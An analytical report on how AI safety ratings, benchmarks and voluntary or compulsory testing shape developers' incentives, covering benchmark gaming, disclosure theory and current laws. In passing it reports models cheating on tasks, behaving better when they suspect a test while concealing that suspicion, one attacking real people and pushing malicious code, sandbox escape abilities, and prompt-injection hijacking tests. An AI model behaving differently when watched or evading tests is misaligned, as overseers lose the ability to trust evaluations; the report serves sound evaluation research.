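Suppose a rater examines ten companies and finds 40 failings at each, 400 in all. It tells each company privately about all 40, then publishes 20 of them, chosen at random. A year later, reviewers who don't know which failings were published check all 400 again. If companies have fixed 60 of the 200 published failings and 40 of the 200 unpublished ones, publicity has probably made a difference. If each repair were independent of the others, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 50. New laws, lawsuits and changes of management would affect both groups about equally, so they would not explain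 the gap. Because the companies are told about all their failings, the experiment would separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being told.

Repairs at one company are unlikely to be independent, since a new head of safety might fix a dozen failings together. The rater would therefore need more companies or several rounds. Companies might also move staff from unpublished problems to published ones, which would produce a gap in repairs between the two groups without any overall improvement. The rater could detect this only by comparing the total number of repairs with the number in years when it published nothing, or everything.

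The rater should choose failings that it can test from outside, such as a model that helps with a particular kind of fraud, rather than flaws in documents, which a company can fix in an afternoon. To learn whether the company had spent more, an auditor would also need confidential access to its staff numbers and computing use before and after publication. Keeping half the failings secret for a year raises an ethical problem, since customers might want to know about them. The rater could reduce this problem by leaving the most dangerous failings out of the experiment and publishing them as soon as the company has had time to respond.

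## Can a developer raise its score without making its systems safer?

Yes, a developer can raise its score without making its systems safer, by training its model for the test or publishing only its best result. The clearest evidence comes from a popular chatbot ranking that doesn't measure safety, but the same methods would work on many safety tests. A score can also mislead without any effort by the developer, if it mostly reflects general capability or the test leaves out the harm that matters. Raters can reduce these problems, but most of the remedies cost money or make scores harder to compare.

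### When only part of the work counts

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied how to pay people who have several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. If the tests cover basic skills but not curiosity, and teaching one leaves less lesson time for the other, a bigger bonus for scores leads teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity. They concluded that a flat salary can be better than a bonus that rewards only part of the job.

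Suppose an AI developer has ten safety staff. Some train the model to refuse harmful requests, which a public test measures. The others look for fraudsters among the model's users, which no test measures. Each task's contribution to safety is the square root of the number of people doing it, so each extra person adds less. If the developer values the two tasks equally, it puts five people on each, and total safety is 4.47 (√5 + √5).

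A public rating then doubles what the company gains from refusals. The company's best response is to move three people from fraud to refusals, leaving eight on refusals and two on fraud. The measured part of safety rises by 26%, but total safety falls to 4.24. If the rating had also led the company to hire two more people, total safety would have risen to 4.65, even with fewer people working on fraud than before. A rating is therefore most likely to reduce total safety when the safety budget stays fixed.

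### Training for the test

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on a test built from Arena questions. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% but improved little on other tasks.

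Many safety benchmarks would be at least as easy to train for, because their questions don't change. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 89% used a fixed dataset. Of the five benchmark builders Li and colleagues interviewed, only one regularly updated a benchmark. That builder thought a question stays valid only until someone shares it, and gave each published set an expiry date. The other four had no plans for updates, mostly because they lacked time, money or any sign that people used their work.

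If the scoring rule is weak, a developer may be able to raise its score without seeing the questions. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 real models tested.

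A program that always answers "unsafe" can score well on R-Judge because the benchmark's score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program gets 100% on the first measure and 52.7% on the second, since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, and its F1 is therefore about 0.69. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97% of the safe records, yet scored only 0.702. A measure that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing. There is no sign that any developer has exploited this weakness, but a company that trained only for the score could end up with a model that constantly raises false alarms.

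### Publishing the best of many tries

Singh and colleagues found that a few favoured developers could test many versions of their models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 unannounced versions on Chatbot Arena, and Google had 10.

Entering several versions of a model and using only the best result can raise a developer's score even if the versions are identical. In one test, two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If a developer entered 27 identical copies with margins that wide, the best would probably score about 20 points too high by luck.

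Meta's versions weren't identical, so the highest-scoring one may also have been a better model. Its higher score would be fair if customers got the same version, but the Arena didn't guarantee that. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, though anyone with access to the Arena could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

Arena's agent safety leaderboard, published in December 2026, covers only open-weight models, so anyone can download a listed model and check its score. The model's developer could still have tried dozens of versions on similar tests before releasing one.

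### Scores that rise with general capability

A developer can also earn a better safety score by making a more capable model, which it would have done anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They checked how closely the models' order on each safety benchmark matched their order on capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

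| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on ETHICS correlated with capability about as strongly as mathematics scores on the two main American university entrance tests correlate with each other, which is about 82%. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

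A safety score that rises with capability may still be accurate. A model that knows more about medicine probably gives safer medical advice, and patients benefit whatever the developer's motive. But such a score gives the developer no reason to spend more on safety, because the capability spending that raises it already pays for itself in other ways. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

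Later work suggests that the link between general ability and safety scores depends on how a benchmark counts success. Wang, Han and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found a correlation of 71% between a general knowledge test and a version of the R-Judge score that counts safe and unsafe records equally. The general knowledge test had a correlation of only 16% with the share of safe records recognized. That correlation had been 85% in the first nine models they tested, so results from a handful of models can be misleading.

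Weak models can also look safe. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its main score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was rated safest of 18 models but came second to last on difficult science questions. It may have done well partly because it was bad at the tasks. If so, a more capable successor that was equally willing to cause harm would score worse.

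### Harms that the test leaves out

Carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side earned good crash ratings while leaving the front passenger less well protected. Safety benchmarks for AI leave similar gaps. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% covered only known types of risk. About 68% tested only a single exchange, so they would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

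A refusal rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues combined refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with estimates from real conversations. The model refused 97.8% of requests involving self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, but requests involving hate were nearly three times as common. By these estimates, in every million requests of all kinds, the model would answer about 11 harmful requests involving self-harm and 69 involving hate. These counts don't measure how serious each answer is, and one bad answer about self-harm may still matter more than six hateful ones.

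A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. They estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was 14 times greater, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage, but it shows why a score that helps a parent choose between two chatbots may be a poor guide to where more safety work would help most.

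### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly recognize when someone is probably testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, according to 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that considers this may still behave the same way. The main problem for published ratings is that evaluation awareness affects models differently, so two scores from the same test may not be comparable.

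In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task on which they sometimes cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Adding the sentence cut the cheating rate of the newer model, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The gap between them doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a rater whose test looks artificial would exaggerate how much the newer model had improved.

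*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved its results substantially in opposite directions. By contrast, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of a test. A rater can't correct for effects like these by subtracting the same amount from every score.

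Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test wouldn't solve the problem, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but revealed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Better scores over time are also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests.

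### Policies written for the graders

A company can raise its scorecard grade with less effort by writing a better document. Suppose DeepSeek, which has no safety framework, scores zero for frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index and then copies Anthropic's framework, which earned a B− (2.7 points). If the reviewers gave the copy the same grade, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by a sixth of those points, from 0.47 to 0.92, and its grade would rise from F to D−. Its models would become safer only if DeepSeek followed the framework.

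Scorecards can also give credit for a promise before anyone knows how the company will carry it out. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, so a scorecard compiled in October could have graded only the pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, which Mowshowitz thinks is plausible.

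Written promises are still useful, because they let outsiders catch a company breaking them. If xAI had not published its honesty threshold, critics could not have pointed out that it had released a model that failed it. Scorecards could give more marks for evidence that a company has kept its promises, such as signed agreements and dated test reports, and deduct marks for breaches. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so heavy penalties might lead companies to write vaguer policies.

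### What raters can do about it

Raters usually keep their questions secret to stop developers from training for the test. This secrecy is limited, because a rater who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the developer's computers. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their own models can collect every question that Arena users send to those models. Raters can ask developers not to keep the questions, or pay for new ones regularly. Including some old questions in each new set would keep scores comparable over time, but those questions would be the most likely to leak.

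Testers can also use fewer questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a method that chooses questions to suit each model, as some computer-based exams do for students. It cut the number of questions about 100-fold on some benchmarks. A rater with 5,000 questions might need only 50 for each model, which would make frequent tests cheaper and expose fewer questions. However, the method would tend to pick the most informative questions repeatedly, so developers might see those first.

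To counter selective publication, Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test privately, for example to three at a time. These rules would make it harder for developers to compare drafts, which is a legitimate use of testing. A rater can also buy access to the released model and test it again. A version that won through luck will tend to score lower the second time, and the rater will know that customers can get the version it tested. But developers can change a model or its filters after release, so the rater has to record the version and date and repeat the test later.

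Margins of error would stop developers from advertising a lead that may be due to chance, but narrow margins are expensive because they require many runs. If one model cheats in 1% of runs and another in 2%, a rater would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Halving a margin takes four times as many runs. Accurate margins would also turn many rankings into ties, so the press would be less interested in the rankings and developers would have less reason to make small improvements.

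Because models may suspect that they are being tested, raters need more realistic tests and stricter scoring. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, without good reason, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests that it thinks nobody real is involved. Following this advice might lower the score of a model that had correctly recognized a harmless simulation, but excusing such behaviour could hide a serious danger.

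The best check would be to compare models' scores with the harm they cause in real use. OpenAI has tried something close to this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method of estimating how often a model will misbehave once people use it. In 8 of the 11 comparisons where the rate of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method was more accurate than assuming the previous rate would continue. Models also suspected they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use. But checking such predictions requires records of real conversations, which raise privacy concerns and which outside raters don't have.

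Outside experts could examine those records at the company, or at least check its tests. In November 2026 Transluce agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI assessing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If Transluce publishes clear results, buyers will know better how far to trust OpenAI's own figures, but they couldn't use the results to compare OpenAI with a developer that hadn't been inspected in the same way.

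## What does voluntary testing miss when a firm need not submit its system?

Voluntary testing tends to miss the developers with the worst results. Experiments and market data show that people judge firms that stay silent too generously, although in theory buyers would assume the worst about them and the missing results wouldn't matter. Raters can test much of what is on sale without asking, but they need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or how its own staff use it.

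### Why silence should give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. It applies when disclosure costs little and a seller can stay silent but can't lie, for instance because the law punishes false advertising. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that the best of the silent firms always has a reason to disclose, because buyers treat all silent firms alike. Once it does, the best remaining firm has the same reason.

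Suppose five developers have models with true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it. Buyers value a model at its published score. They value each model without a published score at the average true score of all such models.

| Developers still silent | Value of a silent model to buyers | Next to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 |
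| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can now infer its score anyway. If markets worked like this, a credible test would not need to be compulsory. Even the worst developer would have a reason to improve, because buyers would pay more if its score rose from 10 to 30.

Suppose that half the buyers ignore a developer's silence and value its model at 50, while the other half still reason as before. If the developers at 30 and 10 both stay silent, the second group of buyers values their models at 20, and the average across all buyers is 35. The developer at 30 would get only 30 by publishing, so it stays silent, as does the developer at 10. The developer at 50 still publishes, because joining the silent group would leave it with an average of 40.

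The two silent developers also have much less reason to make their models safer. If the one at 10 paid for improvements that took it to 30, it would still do best by staying silent, and buyers would still value its model at 35. It would benefit from publishing only if it got above 35. In this example, the rating gives the two developers that most need to improve no incentive to make small improvements.

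### How people treat silence in practice

Jin, Luca and Martin tested the theory on 324 people in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender earned more if the guess was higher, and the receiver earned more if it was closer to the number. Senders couldn't lie. In theory, they should reveal every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever a sender reveals nothing.

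Senders who drew a 4 or 5 revealed it about 95% of the time, but most who drew a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than revealing it, because receivers guessed too high when they saw no number. Receivers understood that hardly anyone would reveal a 1, but they underestimated how often senders revealed a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was one of those. Many participants who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

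Everyone played 45 rounds, but behaviour eventually matched the theory only in the version of the game where participants learned the true number after every round. In the other two versions, receivers never learned what a silent sender had been hiding. Announcing the overall disclosure rates for each number late in the session was not enough to bring behaviour in line with the theory.

The market for AI mostly lacks that condition. A company that buys a model with no published safety results may use it for a year without learning how safe it was, particularly if the people harmed are strangers. The experiment also made suspicion easier than it is in real life. Receivers knew that the sender had a number and could reveal it for free, whereas a customer may not know whether a developer has run a given test. But large buyers may do better than the participants did, because a bank, for example,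 can pay specialists to ask potential suppliers awkward questions.

Similar behavior appears outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that film studios tend to keep their weaker films from critics until release, and that cinema-goers don't fully realize that these films are likely to be worse. Lower-ranked business schools are less likely to show their rankings on their websites. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, even when the city has sent them the grade card.

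*The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) examines salad dressing in American supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in 1994. While labels were voluntary, all the low-fat dressings had one and most of the fattier dressings did not. Once every bottle had a label, sales of some of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Shoppers had probably guessed that unlabelled dressings were fatty but couldn't tell which were the fattiest. If they had assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle, the new labels could only have reassured them. Eating habits were also changing in the 1990s, which may explain part of the fall.

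A firm can have other reasons to keep quiet even if its customers are suspicious, including the cost of testing and publishing. If that cost were equivalent to 15 points in the example above, the developer at 30 would stay silent even with no naive buyers, because publishing would raise its value by only 10. Jin and colleagues also describe theories in which a seller avoids testing its product so that nobody can later demand the results, or withholds a good result because publishing it would make silence harder to explain next time. In another, a drug company doesn't disclose possible health risks for fear of lawsuits. An AI developer that families are suing over a chatbot's advice might well withhold its self-harm test results for the same reason.

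### Developers that publish little

Most Chinese models come with no public safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), it could match published results to only 31 of them. Nine models (1.1%) had these results available at or before launch, when a buyer would most need them. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

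The percentage probably makes these companies look somewhat worse than they are. A developer that releases a model in ten sizes and tests only the largest would score 10%, although its customers would know something about the whole family. The count also goes back to 2021, when few developers published such results. SemiAnalysis could not see private tests, but customers can't see them either. Even so, nine models in almost six years is very few.

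When almost no developers publish safety test results, buyers can infer little from any one company's silence. In theory, the safest Chinese developer would then publish its results and win customers. This has rarely happened, which suggests that developers expect little reward for publishing. That fits the evidence that companies choose Chinese models for price and quality.

Some voluntary tests do not help buyers. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part in its safety tests, and in July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. It has found serious risks, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but most of the results it reports are anonymous. Anonymity may persuade companies to join, but it also means that a company with a dangerous model loses no customers, as with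 the unnamed results that the British institute published in 2024.

There are signs that some developers are disclosing more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that DeepSeek published a risk management policy around the start of December 2026. DeepSeek had no safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July. MiniMax disclosed that its new M4 model could break some modern encryption schemes, escape from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and attack the company's own systems. The five-developer example assumes that buyers prefer a better safety result, so it can't explain a disclosure like MiniMax's. An alarming result on a hacking test also advertises a capable model, so developers may be more willing to publish it than a result showing that the model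 gives in to fraudsters.

### Companies that don't answer the survey

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey averaged 1.83 in its AI Safety Index, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. This looks like unraveling, with the better companies disclosing information and the worst withholding it.

The companies near the boundary fit the theory less well. Z.ai answered the survey and admitted that it had no safety framework and had commissioned no outside tests before releasing its model. It scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer, scored 0.87. Candour seems to have helped Z.ai very little, though the two companies differ in other ways. A company in Z.ai's position might reasonably decide that the next survey isn't worth answering.

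A company that doesn't respond to one rater may also still accept scrutiny from others. The institute sent out its survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. xAI didn't answer the survey, but between those dates it agreed to let the US government test its models.

Companies that do answer the survey can still leave things out. Anthropic, the top scorer, named an outside tester but didn't specify when the tests took place or whether the tester had financial ties to the company. A yes-or-no entry for "answered the survey" hides these gaps. Publishing the number of questions each company left blank would be more informative.

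### What developers show outsiders before release

The table summarizes the institute's information on outside testing of the five companies' main models before release.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | A version with no refusal training or filters | OpenAI must approve findings from before release |
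| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters switched off | Google DeepMind writes its own summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK government institute | An unreleased version, including its written reasoning | The tester may publish after Anthropic's review |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organizations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and Scale | A version with no refusal training or filters | Not specified |
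| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None | None | None |

This access goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. A tester with a version that never refuses can find out what the model can do, and so how much damage would follow if someone bypassed its safeguards. But the developer chooses the testers, the subjects and the timetable. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access for any tester was between two and three weeks, with a cap on the number of requests, while criminals can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale.

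The institute asked about testers with no financial or governance ties to the company. Meta's list includes Scale for testing whether Muse Spark resists harmful requests, although Meta owns almost half of Scale. OpenAI was more careful, naming only the two government institutes and the non-profit METR as having no financial ties to it. It said that it offers to pay all its testers but never makes payment depend on the result.

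Developers also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over what goes into the document they publish with a new model, which OpenAI calls a system card. This control does not necessarily distort the findings. METR published one of its own reports on an OpenAI model after the company had reviewed it, and said that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone. Readers can give that report more weight than a developer's summary, because METR would damage its reputation if the statement were false.

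No company in the index mentions hiring outsiders to check its own tests for dangerous capabilities. An outside tester may find a flaw the company missed, but that is different from reviewing the company's records to see whether it ran its tests properly and drew the right conclusion.

### Government testing by agreement

The US government tests new models through CAISI, a centre within NIST. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024 and have since updated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs on 5 May 2026.

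By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of government can take part, and some of the work can be done in classified facilities. The testing focuses on national security. For GPT-5.5, CAISI tested skills in biology and hacking, which matter a great deal but don't help a parent judge whether the chatbot is good for a teenager.

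The announcement doesn't require developers to submit every model, wait for the results before release or publish them, and it includes no penalty for leaving. A developer could therefore probably skip a model or end its agreement, and its customers might never find out. NIST's face recognition test had a similar gap, because Amazon could promote its software to police without entering the test. The government also hasn't published its August 2026 evaluation framework, so buyers can't use it to judge what a tested model has achieved.

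The UK's AI Security Institute gets some of the deepest access. Anthropic gave it unreleased versions of Claude Opus 4.7, which the institute tested for hacking ability and for signs that the model might act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards for GPT-5.5, the design of the system that monitors users, and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI says this made weaknesses easier to find. Like CAISI, the institute depends on developers to provide this access.

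Much of what the two institutes learn stays private, and not only because developers want it to. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including the two governments for some of their tests, prefer not to share their full findings. They have good reasons, such as the risk that a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. But a private result can't affect which developer customers choose, so it can improve safety only if the developer fixes the problem or the government acts on it.

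### Testing without permission

CAISI's most detailed published comparisons cover models that nobody submitted, including Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. CAISI measured how easily an attacker could hijack this model when it worked as an agent. It combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide the instructions (an email, a calendar event or a document), which gave 12 combinations. For each combination, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, picked the most successful, and measured how often that attack worked on a separate set.

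Choosing the best attack imitates a real attacker, who would also keep whatever worked. Using separate scenarios for the final measurement matters because one of the 31 attacks will probably do well on the first set partly by luck. CAISI also included American closed models in the comparison. Z.ai had published no results of its own on this risk, so the test filled that gap.

A buyer can read a 21-page government report on GLM-5.2, whose developer didn't have to submit anything, but may find only a few paragraphs, in the developer's own document, on an American model that its developer handed over before release. That is a strange outcome for anyone who hopes openness with testers will help a company's reputation.

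Raters can test a closed model through its public service, as Artificial Analysis and the *Gender Shades* researchers did, but developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, which safety testers need to make. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that researchers therefore risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research. Without such a promise, a university group may avoid the riskiest tests or keep its results to itself.

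Several developers run bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, but the rules often prevent participants from publishing what they find. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to defeat all five of its questions on biological risks for GPT-5.5. Both require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. This secrecy protects the public while developers repair their models, but it also keeps some of the most informative failures out of any public score. Google lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw if they give it notice, though they can forfeit the reward for some kinds of disclosure. xAI's bounty covers only ordinary security faults, not the behaviour of its models.

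A tester with complete freedom to attack the public service would still learn little about what happens inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after its own staff were using the model widely, whereas Meta said its outside tests came first. The order matters because some dangers begin before any customer has access. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and enough independence could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. The institute focuses on public releases when it grades tests for dangerous capabilities, because companies disclose too little about internal use.

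A developer could also discover such a danger and tell nobody. OpenAI reported that if a model exceeds the level of risk the company considers unacceptable and the company doesn't release it, no written policy requires the company to notify an outside body. In its framework, Google DeepMind states only that it aims to share relevant information with governments in such a case.

Testing without permission may become harder for open-weight models too. Ma reports that MiniMax and DeepSeek have begun to delay releasing the parameters of their most advanced models, so raters have to use the public service in the meantime. MiniMax has also removed some of M4's abilities from the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. These precautions are sensible, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But they prevent foreign raters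 from testing the full version of M4, which may need testing most.

### Is voluntary access worth having?

The best argument for voluntary access is that willing developers can show testers things an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. The British institute could probe OpenAI's monitoring system because OpenAI explained how it worked. A company that had to admit inspectors might supply the minimum and have its lawyers check every answer.

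Voluntary agreements are also quick, since CAISI could start testing as soon as a developer signed. NIST describes them as flexible enough to keep up with rapid progress in AI, whereas a law that named particular tests could be out of date by the time it took effect. Developers may share trade secrets more readily with a tester they trust to protect them. When outsiders test its models before release, Google DeepMind doesn't record what they type, so the testers can protect their methods from the company.

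These advantages apply only to developers that take part. Z.ai commissioned no outside tests, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Some of the cooperation may also owe more to the prospect of a law than to goodwill. The three agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the White House was considering requiring government clearance for new models before release.

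A tester that depends on developers' goodwill also has a reason to be lenient. If CAISI published a damaging report on an unreleased American model, the developer might not submit the next one. CAISI takes no such risk when it criticizes a Chinese model that it downloaded. This could explain part of the difference between what it publishes about American and Chinese models, although national loyalty and secrecy about weapons could also explain it.

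Raters could make voluntary testing more useful to buyers by labeling untested AI models, as American car dealers label unrated cars. A rater could list every major model and mark each one as tested, not yet tested or declined, with the date and the version. "Not yet tested" needs its own label because testers sometimes run out of time. METR, for example, didn't evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

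Labels like these could make staying silent less worthwhile for developers. Suppose they cut the share of unsuspecting buyers in the earlier example from a half to a quarter. If the developers at 30 and 10 both stayed silent, buyers would value their models at an average of 27.5 instead of 35, so the developer at 30 would do better to publish. The developer at 10 would still stay silent, because the remaining unsuspecting buyers would value its model at 50, raising the average across all buyers to 20.

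## Would compulsory testing create stronger pressure?

Compulsory testing would put stronger market pressure on developers if they also had to publish results that buyers could compare. None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe requires this. They mostly hold a developer to its own written policy. The leading proposal in Congress would add outside examiners, but developers would choose and pay them.

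### Four different duties

People who call for compulsory testing may have any of four legal duties in mind:

- to test a model;
- to let outsiders test it;
- to publish results that buyers can compare with other developers' results;
- to meet a minimum standard.

Compulsory testing without publication creates no pressure from customers, because they never see the results. It may still improve safety, because staff may fix the problems they find, and a company that has recorded a danger can't easily tell a court that it didn't know. Outside testers make the results more believable, but only to people who see them, and much of what the US and British government institutes find stays private.

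Compulsory testing creates pressure through the market only if the results are published. In the earlier example of five developers, half the buyers ignored silence, so the developers with scores of 30 and 10 both stayed silent and buyers valued their models at 35. If the law made everyone publish, buyers would value those two models at 30 and 10. The worst developer would then gain 20 points in buyers' valuation by improving its score from 10 to 30, whereas before it would have gained nothing. Compulsory window stickers on American cars work this way.

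A minimum standard replaces market pressure. A developer whose model falls short can't sell it, even if customers would buy it. A minimum is therefore most useful against harms that customers have no reason to care about, such as a model helping fraudsters. It also applies to the least careful developer, whose model criminals could otherwise use even if many customers had left.

### What the law requires in December 2026

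California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but neither takes effect until January 2027.

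Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. The table sorts the four sets of rules by duty and is based mainly on the comparison in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| | Test? | Let outsiders test? | Publish comparable results? | Meet a minimum? |
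|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Must assess catastrophic risks, by its own methods | No, but must say whether it used outsiders | Must publish results, but there is no common test | Only its own framework |
| New York (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in California | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | As in California | As in California |
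| European Union | Must evaluate its models | Not under the Act; the code requires it, with exceptions | No common test | Must reduce serious risks, but there is no set score |

Developers who sign the European code can skip outside evaluators if a model resembles one already considered safe, or if they can't find qualified experts. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

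The audit in Illinois will check whether a company follows its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to test for ten dangers and tests for nine, while another promises to test for two and tests for both. Only the second would get a clean audit, although the first tested for far more. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Bad publicity would probably hurt a developer with billions in sales more than these fines would.

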